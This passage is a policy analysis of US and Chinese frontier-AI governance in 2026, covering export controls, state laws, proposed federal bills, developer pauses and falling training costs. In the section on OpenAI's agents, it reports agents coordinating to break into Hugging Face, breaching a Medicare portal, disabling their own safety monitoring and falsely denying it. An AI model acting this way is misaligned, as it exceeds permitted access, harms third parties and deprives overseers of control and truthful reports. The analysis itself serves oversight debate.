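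Developers can also ask the government to assess a model that is still "under development," which could give officials an early look at a dangerous system. But asking is voluntary, and the tests cover only cyberattacks, so a model that was good at biology, or at escaping its operators' control, might never qualify. The order also states that it does not authorize any compulsory licensing of new models.

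Ten days after signing it, the administration made Anthropic get a license. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools" it can use if they don't take the voluntary route. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the arrangement was a "de-facto licensing regime." OpenAI seems to have drawn the same lesson. It complied when the government asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, a request reported by DW.

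That gives Washington more influence than its written rules suggest, much as the CAC's filing procedure gives Beijing more. But this influence is a poor basis for a bargain with China, because Beijing can't count on rules it can't read. The administration drew up the details of the voluntary framework in private, and on September 9 a coalition of advocacy groups was still asking Trump to publish them, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

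### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a further set of promises at the White House. The four-point accord covers internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, sees it as a decision to let the industry keep regulating itself.

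The administration has since given the six companies until December 31, 2026, to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to Reuters and to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to the Reuters story, which The Jerusalem Post carried as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

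Auditors could help with the hardest part of policing, which is learning what happens inside a laboratory before a product appears. How much they help depends on what they may see and whom they must tell. If an auditor reports only to the company's board, the board can hear a warning and still decide to continue. The deadlines are also awkward, since the companies are supposed to hire auditors a month before the standards are due.

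The accord has no legal force, though the White House is considering whether to give it some, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. For now, a company that broke its promises would face embarrassment and perhaps another letter from Lutnick.

### What California and New York require

The binding American rules on frontier AI come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. China's draft export controls use the same number. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face the strictest requirements. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Before releasing a model, they must publish a summary of those assessments. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries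 of the risks from models they use only in-house. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

SB 53 therefore reaches some in-house use, which China's Interim Measures exempt.

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company subject to the full law.

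New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In May 2026, Illinois legislators passed a bill that includes incident reporting.

None of these laws lets a state official order a halt, but they may let states enforce a company's own commitments. If a developer promised in its published framework to pause training once a model could help build a biological weapon, and then kept training, California could sue it for breaking the promise. A developer could avoid that risk by promising less in its framework.

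### How late officials heard about OpenAI's agents

In the summer of 2026, a series of failures involving OpenAI's agents tested how quickly governments learn what is happening inside an American laboratory. In July, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had been communicating on a message board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026).

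The public had a detailed account of that attack within about a month but waited longer to learn about others. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026) reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by October 16, most of them from May or June. In June one of its agents breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data. Australia's government did not hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026).

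Three months is a long time not to know about a breach in your own systems. American officials may have learned of some cases before the public did. But OpenAI had a testing agreement with CAISI and was subject to SB 53 the whole time, and neither was designed to catch such incidents quickly. CAISI mostly tests models before their release. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone is killed or injured, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that broke into a data portal and injured nobody would probably not meet that definition.

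*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reported two recent cases that OpenAI described on October 20. In both, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. A government that relies on a developer's reports therefore depends on monitoring that can fail without the developer's knowledge.

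California sued OpenAI on November 16, about four months after the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, November 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The suit shows that a state is willing to take a leading developer to court, but it came after the harm, and a large penalty could be years away.

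In another suit, filed in San Francisco on November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026). Regulators cannot yet order such a halt. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices. If they won, a judge would halt frontier training in the United States without any action by Congress or the president. But judges seldom issue such sweeping orders under a general consumer law, and the companies would certainly appeal.

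### Three bills

In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals before it to give the federal government more power over frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in how close they come to letting an official halt a training run.

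| Proposal | What it adds | Could the government halt a run? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Power to block a dangerous model, but no binding federal safety standards | Doubtful, since officials would have no fixed standard to apply before a model was finished |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Not through the approval rule, which applies after training |
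| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow | Probably, if a limit on growth includes an order to pause |

The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a bargain with China would need. It would put evaluators inside laboratories, where they could see a training run in progress, and it would limit the growth of capabilities, which would give them a reason to interrupt the run. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to other people. But the draft had only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, so even a law signed at the end of 2026 would do little before the middle of 2028.

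Schiff's approach would still be useful against a company that wants to sell its model, since a developer that expects a refusal has less reason to pay for training. Like China's filing procedure, it would do little about a company that plans to keep its system in-house.

### Punishing a company and restraining the state

American law can punish developers harshly in one narrow area, export control. A person who deliberately breaks the export-control act faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, and Lutnick threatened Anthropic with "prompt criminal and civil penalties." If an executive sent a model's weights abroad in violation of an export-control order, prosecutors would have a familiar kind of case. An executive who carried out a reckless training run in the United States would probably have committed no federal crime, unless the run led to one, such as hacking.

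Washington has done the least to restrain its own agencies. The June executive order asks private developers to submit their models, and the companies that signed the White House Accord promised to control and audit their own work. State laws generally can't bind federal agencies. If the Pentagon or an Energy Department laboratory trained a prohibited model, none of these measures would give an official outside the agency the power to stop the training.

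The NSA decides which models are dangerous enough for the government to examine, and it also breaks into foreign computer networks. A model with exceptional hacking skills is both a threat to the agency's defensive mission and a valuable tool for its offensive one. Chinese officials would want to know what happens to such a model after the 30 days, and Washington has no public rule on this.

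## Whether either government wants to hold its developers back

Neither government has yet had to choose between stopping a project close to AGI and letting it continue, so predictions about that choice rest on what each has said and done so far. A leader's speech about the dangers of AI is weak evidence, because it requires almost no sacrifice and a leader who meant to race might give the same one. A company that delays a product loses money, but the delay shows the company's priorities, not the government's. The best evidence would be a government giving up growth or military advantage to keep AI under control.

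### What Chinese leaders say about losing control

Xi has used the phrase "loss of control" (失控) at least twice in 2026. In January he used it at a study session of the Politburo, the party's top two dozen officials, while discussing future technologies in general. In July he applied it to AI in a public speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in Stanford's DigiChina forum, knew of no earlier case where he had done so.

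Arcesati thinks Xi probably meant AI systems that run amok. But she is unsure whether China's leaders share alignment researchers' fear that a capable system will pursue goals its makers never intended. Chinese officials have long demanded "controllable" AI, a word that can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. The day before the speech, the party's theory journal published an essay in which human control included preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI. Arcesati did notice one hint of a more technical worry in Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, which could mean he is concerned about flaws in the models themselves.

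Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group thinks Chinese leaders are putting more emphasis on AI safety. They used to mention it near the end of a speech, if at all, but Xi gave it a prominent place in Shanghai and had discussed it at a national science conference a few days before. Lu suggests one reason is that as Chinese models approach the frontier, Beijing has more to gain from showing foreign audiences that it shares their concerns, particularly in countries where it hopes people will adopt Chinese AI.

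Xi's practical proposals have also moved slowly. The official summary of a Politburo session in April 2025 called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. At the time, Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, described this as one of the most specific discussions of safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document. Fifteen months later, in Shanghai, Xi was still calling for such systems.

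Some Chinese government advisers have given loss of control a fairly low priority. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated loss of control over AGI "medium-low", because the harm would be very severe but seemed unlikely in the near term. An official who accepted that rating would find it hard to justify halting a valuable training run. However, CAICT also wanted long-term monitoring, and its ranking predates the rapid advances of 2026.

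Zhou Hui, the legal scholar who led work on the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' model AI law, has proposed giving China's cabinet explicit power to suspend the development of AI that threatens human survival. AI Safety in China reported that Zhou admits Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law at all.

### Growth targets and favored companies

Chinese officials have numerical targets for spreading AI. The current Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) includes a target of raising the core digital industries to 12.5 percent of the economy. Under a related policy, "AI Plus", the target for adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices is more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Beijing rewards local officials for growth, so they gain more from meeting such targets than from preventing a dangerous training run that few people would know about.

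The leadership also supports the companies it would have to restrain. At the April 2025 session, Xi called for China to secure a competitive edge in AI and promised tax incentives, financing, government purchases and help recruiting talent. Four days later he visited a Shanghai center for start-ups that build large models. Earlier that year, after DeepSeek released R1, its founder Liang Wenfeng met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

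The Chinese government doesn't always put economic growth first. In 2021 it banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects and destroyed most of an industry worth roughly $100 billion, partly because it thought the cost of tutoring discouraged parents from having children. But the tutoring companies had no military value, and China wasn't competing with the United States in tutoring.

### AGI or wide use

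Outsiders disagree about whether China's leaders want AGI or mainly want people and businesses to use existing AI. If the leaders aren't trying to build AGI, they would give up less by promising to prevent it.

Most official documents support the second reading. The summary of the April 2025 session stressed practical applications and mentioned neither AGI nor generative AI, and the guest lecturer was a specialist in computer vision. According to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026), the state body that tracks internet use reported more than 700 million users of generative AI in China in June 2026, 98 million more than six months earlier, and 10,740 companies working on AI models, agents, robots and related products. Zheng Ning, a law professor quoted in the article, says policy used to focus on technological breakthroughs but now also covers how to use and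 govern AI.

In support of the first reading, Xi also used the same Politburo session to ask for fundamental breakthroughs and for self-reliance in advanced chips, both of which an AGI project would need. In April 2023 the Politburo said that China should attach importance to developing 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for AGI, although it can also mean "general-purpose AI". Liang has said openly that DeepSeek's goal is AGI, and he was still able to meet Xi. If the Chinese government wanted AGI, it would also have good reason not to say so while Washington was deciding which chips to sell.

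The public record fits a Chinese goal of wide AI use better than a goal of building AGI, but that is only mildly reassuring. The companies that supply China's offices and factories with AI agents earn more if the agents can do more, so they have a reason to keep training stronger models even if nobody in Beijing has decided to pursue AGI. An agent good enough to meet the goals of AI Plus might come close to AGI, and a ban on AGI would then deprive Beijing of something it wants very much.

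### What Chinese developers publish and postpone

Beijing would find it easier to restrain its developers if they already restrained themselves, but the leading ones rarely publish safety-test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026, and could match published safety-test results to only 31 of them (3.6 percent), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies had published results for nine of the models by the time of launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813.

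These figures cover only what the companies published, and they may have run other tests privately. Those with public chatbots almost certainly did, because the CAC's filing procedure requires it, though the required tests mostly concern political content. American officials still can't give a Chinese company credit for tests they haven't seen. The total probably also includes many minor models that nobody would expect to be dangerous, given the number of releases from only nine companies, so a count of flagship models alone would be more useful.

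In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance under CAICT. The text closely followed the promises made in Seoul, which, according to AI Frontiers, the Chinese signatories did not keep. In July 2025 Chinese companies renewed the domestic commitments and put slightly more emphasis on preventing the risks of frontier models. DeepSeek did not take part. That month the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a detailed framework for managing such risks, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models.

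In 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai held back GLM-5.3, a model it had trained to find security flaws in software, because of what the model could do. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on the CyberGym test, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai announced that it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model.

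The delay reduced Z.ai's head start, but the company acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model once the weights were public. The decision to delay may not have been entirely Z.ai's, since Reuters had reported in July that the authorities were talking to the company about restricting foreign access to advanced models.

In October, Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, offered an explanation for such limited caution, reported in 凤凰网's *美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026). He said that people in China probably feel the risks of AI less than Americans do, and that Chinese developers must first catch up. He expects them to reach the same conclusions as the Americans once their models are good enough to reveal the dangers. The GLM-5.3 delay fits this prediction, since Z.ai became more careful when its model became good at hacking. But even the American developers most worried about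 their models have kept building stronger ones.

### Racing language in Washington

American leaders openly describe AI as a race. In September 2026, after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump told reporters that "Whoever wins AI, wins" and dismissed the fear of a robot takeover as a hoax (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Qi reported that Bessent thought AI companies should answer for what they create but wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told frightened companies to slow down on their own and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission."

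In a post that same week, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also boasted that his administration had stopped Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things and claimed great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*). Two weeks later he signed the voluntary White House Accord with six of those companies, and in November he spoke of "joint guardrails" with China. A Chinese official could use this record to support almost any view of what Trump would do.

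Personnel decisions are better evidence because they require the government to give something up. When the White House pushed Collin Burns out of CAISI in April, four days after he started, it deprived an agency with few staff of a leader who had worked in a frontier laboratory. A government determined to catch dangerous models would have been reluctant to do that. The decision suggests that a quarrel with one company mattered more to the White House than testing did, though it doesn't prove that the White House opposed testing, since CAISI went on evaluating models.

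The Pentagon has shown little interest in restraint. Earlier in 2026 it labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Having punished a supplier for setting these limits, the Pentagon seems unlikely to accept tighter ones to satisfy China.

### What American developers have asked for and given up

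On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading American developers asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The 1,386 signatories included Amodei, Ilya Sutskever and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They did not ask for a slowdown yet, but wanted one to be possible if the world needed it.

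They gave up little by signing. Supporters of both governments attributed calls for a slowdown to self-interest. That September, Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and concluded that the whole thing was a hoax. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) pointed out that the companies calling for a slowdown were still adding computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares.

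Some developers have since gone beyond signing and have paused or delayed training. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, Kahn (2026) reported, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the pause. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier. It also moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment and other safety work from the teams that make its models more capable, Rojas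 (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He estimates that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers.

The delay may affect Anthropic's business substantially but do little for safety. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company loses much less progress than the length of the delay would imply. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects a larger effect from another of Anthropic's promises, which is to wait 14 days before using each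 new frontier model to improve later ones. If the company did this throughout a period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later than it otherwise would.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to look further ahead. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even the 60-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by about four months, because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two.

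Anthropic's sacrifice is therefore fairly good evidence that the company will accept losses for safety, but it isn't evidence about the US government. It does make policing a little easier to imagine, because a president would face less resistance to a pause that a leading developer had already asked for than to one that had to be imposed on the whole industry. After some earlier slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that they were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than case-by-case decisions.

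### Does each side's restraint depend on the other's?

People in China and the United States say they would slow down if the other country did. The July signatories wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. A Fudan University analysis of Anthropic's proposals concluded that a pause would need both the United States and China.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem in terms of game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, so learning that the rival has stopped is only a reason to race harder. In an "assurance game", which is more hopeful, each player likes mutual restraint best and races only if it expects the other to race. Someone who sincerely promises to stop if the rival stops has the preferences of a player in an assurance game,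 so good information about the rival could change their decision.

The companies' conduct partly supports the promise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai have all made small sacrifices without waiting for anyone else, but the companies attach conditions to large ones. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development in June 2026, but said that it could hold only if the leading laboratories joined and could credibly show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in the article, thought Amodei really wanted to continue at full speed. Anthropic's six-week delay that winter is some evidence against this, though Giansiracusa could reply that a good reputation is worth so short a delay.

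Political leaders don't fit the pattern as well. If Trump believes that the danger is a hoax, a Chinese promise to stop would give him no reason to do the same. Xu's explanation doesn't depend on the United States either, since he expects Chinese developers to become cautious when their own models become dangerous. In both cases, beliefs about the technology matter more than beliefs about the rival. Chinese restraint might, however, answer House Speaker Mike Johnson's objection that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium.

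The reaction to Amodei's September essay shows how easily each side can misread the other. Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that helps China, while Chinese state media called it a plan to contain China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Beijing had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei had asked for chip controls and written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, responded by complaining about "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*).

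Lifland's group suggests something close to an experiment, in which the United States would first pause AI research and development, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If Beijing seemed determined to race anyway, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Chinese officials would find it difficult to dismiss an expensive pause as a ploy when it came from a government that had talked constantly about winning.

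Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He and Lifland differ mainly over how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and the United States might get some of that time by giving up part of its lead. Lifland thinks the work will take many years, far longer than any lead over China. If he is right, the United States can't make itself safe unless China holds back too.

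### Acts that are hard to explain otherwise

Beijing could have done most of what it has done without wanting to restrain its developers. It could have warned about loss of control to impress foreign audiences, and restricted exports of large models to protect a commercial lead. It has also reportedly discouraged Chinese companies from buying some of Nvidia's chips, which probably slows their work but seems intended to help Chinese chipmakers.

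The strongest example of China holding back its developers dates from 2023. Baidu presented its ERNIE chatbot in March but could not open it to the general public until the end of August, after the CAC had approved it. ChatGPT had been available in other countries since November 2022. Beijing wanted to catch up, but it accepted a delay in an important technology because it feared what chatbots might say about politics. Whether it would accept a longer delay for fear of losing control depends on whether its leaders come to see that danger as equally real, which is unclear from their speeches.

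The strongest evidence that the US government is willing to hold its developers back is the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The administration issued it even though the president says that winning is everything, and it led Anthropic to withdraw the most capable public American model from all users for more than two weeks. The administration's dislike of Anthropic may explain part of this. But officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which suggests they were willing to give up some commercial advantage to keep hacking tools away from foreign governments and criminals.

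In both countries, the government has delayed the public's access to a model while its developer remained free to train the next one. A bargain over AGI would require a broader willingness to restrain developers. Neither government is publicly known to have stopped a training run, or limited one of its own military projects, because it feared losing control of the result. If either did so to a project it badly wanted, its rival would have better evidence of that willingness than all the speeches so far have provided.

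## How falling training costs and foreign data centers change the task

A government willing to hold back its developers would have more of them to watch each year, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. Developers can also start from a trained model someone else published, or train on chips in another country, where their own government has no inspectors.

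### From 29,000 chips to 29

California's SB 53 applies to training runs above 10²⁶ operations (FLOP). A chip that does 400 trillion (4 × 10¹⁴) useful operations a second does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ in a day, so a run at that threshold takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips for 100 days. Those chips, with their servers and cooling, draw roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes.

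If better methods cut the compute needed for the same result to a third each year, the run would need 1/27 as much after three years. About 1,070 chips and 1.5 megawatts would then be enough, and the chips would fit in a corner of an ordinary data center.

The usual estimate of algorithmic progress was long threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates between roughly threefold and fourfold, including a 2025 guess by Amodei. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is about tenfold a year, counting all stages of training. He puts an 80 percent chance on the true rate being between twofold and fiftyfold.

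| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips needed after three years | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3,600 | 5 megawatts |
| 3× | 1,070 | 1.5 megawatts |
| 10× | 29 | 40 kilowatts |
| 50× | Fewer than one | Under 1 kilowatt |

The last row is hard to believe, which suggests that projecting the fastest rates three years ahead is a mistake. But even at the tenfold rate, the run would need only four ordinary servers.

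Estimates vary widely because companies seldom publish how much compute they used, and the tests that measure ability soon become too easy. One way to estimate the rate of improvement is to pick a level of ability and see how much less compute later models needed to reach it. This method can give absurd results when there are only a few models to compare. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless reading of one case would imply an improvement of about 244 million times in a year. Ho concedes that one of his earlier estimates may have been several times too fast.

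A government worried about small developers needs to know how fast they can copy what leading developers have already done. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has used to reach a known score, and estimates that this amount may be falling 60-fold each year. Followers can use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the compute.

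Small developers may also gain less than these rates imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured gains may come from a few innovations that work better at larger scale. In its experiments, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. However, these experiments were tiny, and the paper extrapolates from them to runs about 100,000 times larger.

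The newest data are in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in 2022–2025. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by the pseudonymous gw, gives a less dramatic explanation: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once. More compute also lowers the loss, so the acceleration can't all be attributed to better efficiency. It is still a reason not to plan around rates of efficiency improvement estimated from older models.

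### Who could assemble such a cluster

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many organizations could assemble a cluster of a given size, but chip totals and prices allow a rough estimate. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. That is enough for about 69 clusters equivalent to 29,000 H100s each, or nearly 1,900 equivalent to 1,070 each, although a few companies buy most of the chips.

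Chips are much scarcer in China. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 percent as much compute as the United States. If American organizations own the equivalent of 10 million H100s, which is a cautious assumption, Chinese organizations own the equivalent of about 500,000. That would be enough for 17 clusters of the largest size in the table below, or about 470 of the middle size.

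The rental bills assume a price of $2 per chip per hour.

| Cluster | Bill for 100 days | US organizations | Chinese organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29,000 chips | $139 million | 10–20 | 5–10 |
| 1,070 chips | $5 million | Several hundred | 50–200 |
| 29 chips | $140,000 | Tens of thousands | Thousands |

These counts are guesses and could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The top row covers the leading developers and cloud companies, plus perhaps a government laboratory or two in the United States. For the middle row, 36Kr's count of 305 Chinese models in 2024 suggests that well over a hundred Chinese organizations had some practice in training models. Renting a 29-chip cluster for 100 days costs less than many American engineers earn in a year, so almost any technology company or university department could afford it.

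Many of these organizations would lack the skill to use their chips well. But officials now need to keep track of perhaps 25 organizations in the two countries, and within a few years that number could grow to hundreds or thousands. Their work would then be more like that of tax agencies, which audit only some taxpayers, than that of bank supervisors, who monitor every bank.

### Why a fixed threshold weakens

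A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. If training methods become ten times more efficient each year, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP set today would in a year permit a model that would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train with today's methods. To keep forbidding the same level of ability, regulators would have to lower the limit to 10²⁵ FLOP after one year, 10²⁴ after two and 10²³ after three. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) expects compute limits to become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card is ever enough to train a dangerous model.

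A fixed compute threshold also covers more developers each year, because their budgets grow. Compute used in leading training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Longterm Wiki reports that Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. An old threshold can therefore burden many unremarkable models and still miss a dangerous one trained efficiently enough to stay below it.

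With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors deal with large companies with lawyers and compliance staff. At 10²³, they would also deal with a university group modeling proteins, a bank training a fraud detector and a carmaker working on driver assistance. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP, which three chips could complete in 100 days. Nearly all such work is harmless. Barnett would permit training in narrow, safe fields, but officials would then have to check that a model described as a protein model is one.

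Governments could also try to slow the fall in costs by restricting research into more efficient training. Barnett thinks they would need some restrictions of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months. In the United States, researchers who wanted to publish a new method would probably challenge such a rule on free-speech grounds, as Bernstein did with encryption. Chinese officials could suppress a Chinese paper more easily, but they could not suppress the same idea if it appeared in an American one.

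### More ability from a finished model

Developers can also improve a model's reasoning and coding after pretraining by using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-5 used less total training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on the later training of a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

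This is a problem for Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. In a reply titled *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), agrees that pretraining loss is useful but notes that it isn't affected by the reinforcement learning that follows. A developer that reached the limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning, or use the wait to find better training methods.

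Regulators can count the later training too, as SB 53 does toward its 10²⁶ threshold. Such a rule is much harder to enforce if one company does the pretraining and another, perhaps in a different country, does the rest.

Developers can also get better results from a model without training it further by letting it work longer on each problem, which a limit on training does not cover. Barnett thinks governments might then have to monitor how people use AI as well as how they train it. If dangerous results required a great deal of computing, at least only large data centers that officials were already watching could produce them.

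### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can build on the model without repeating its training. Barnett points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so neither Beijing nor Washington could recall all the copies.

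The best open models trail the best publicly sold closed models by about three months on Raschka's measure, and by six to seven months in cybersecurity on Epoch AI's. If those gaps persist, by about the summer anyone could download an open model as capable as a closed one released in January. Even if the two governments enforced a ban perfectly from tomorrow, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still be in circulation.

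To prevent this, a government has to stop a dangerous release before it happens. The United States has no rule for doing so. In January 2025 the Biden administration wrote a license requirement for exporting the weights of advanced closed models, but the requirement exempted published weights and never took effect. The Commerce Department formally removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

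Webster is sure Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, and infers that Beijing hasn't so far considered the risk unacceptable. Open models win users and attention abroad for Chinese companies, while a shortage of chips makes it hard for those companies to serve customers directly. Cheung and Wang add that chipmakers in China can tune their hardware to a published model, and that Chinese banks, ministries and military units can run it offline on secret data. The automatic licenses for open-weight models in Announcement No. 48 fit these aims.

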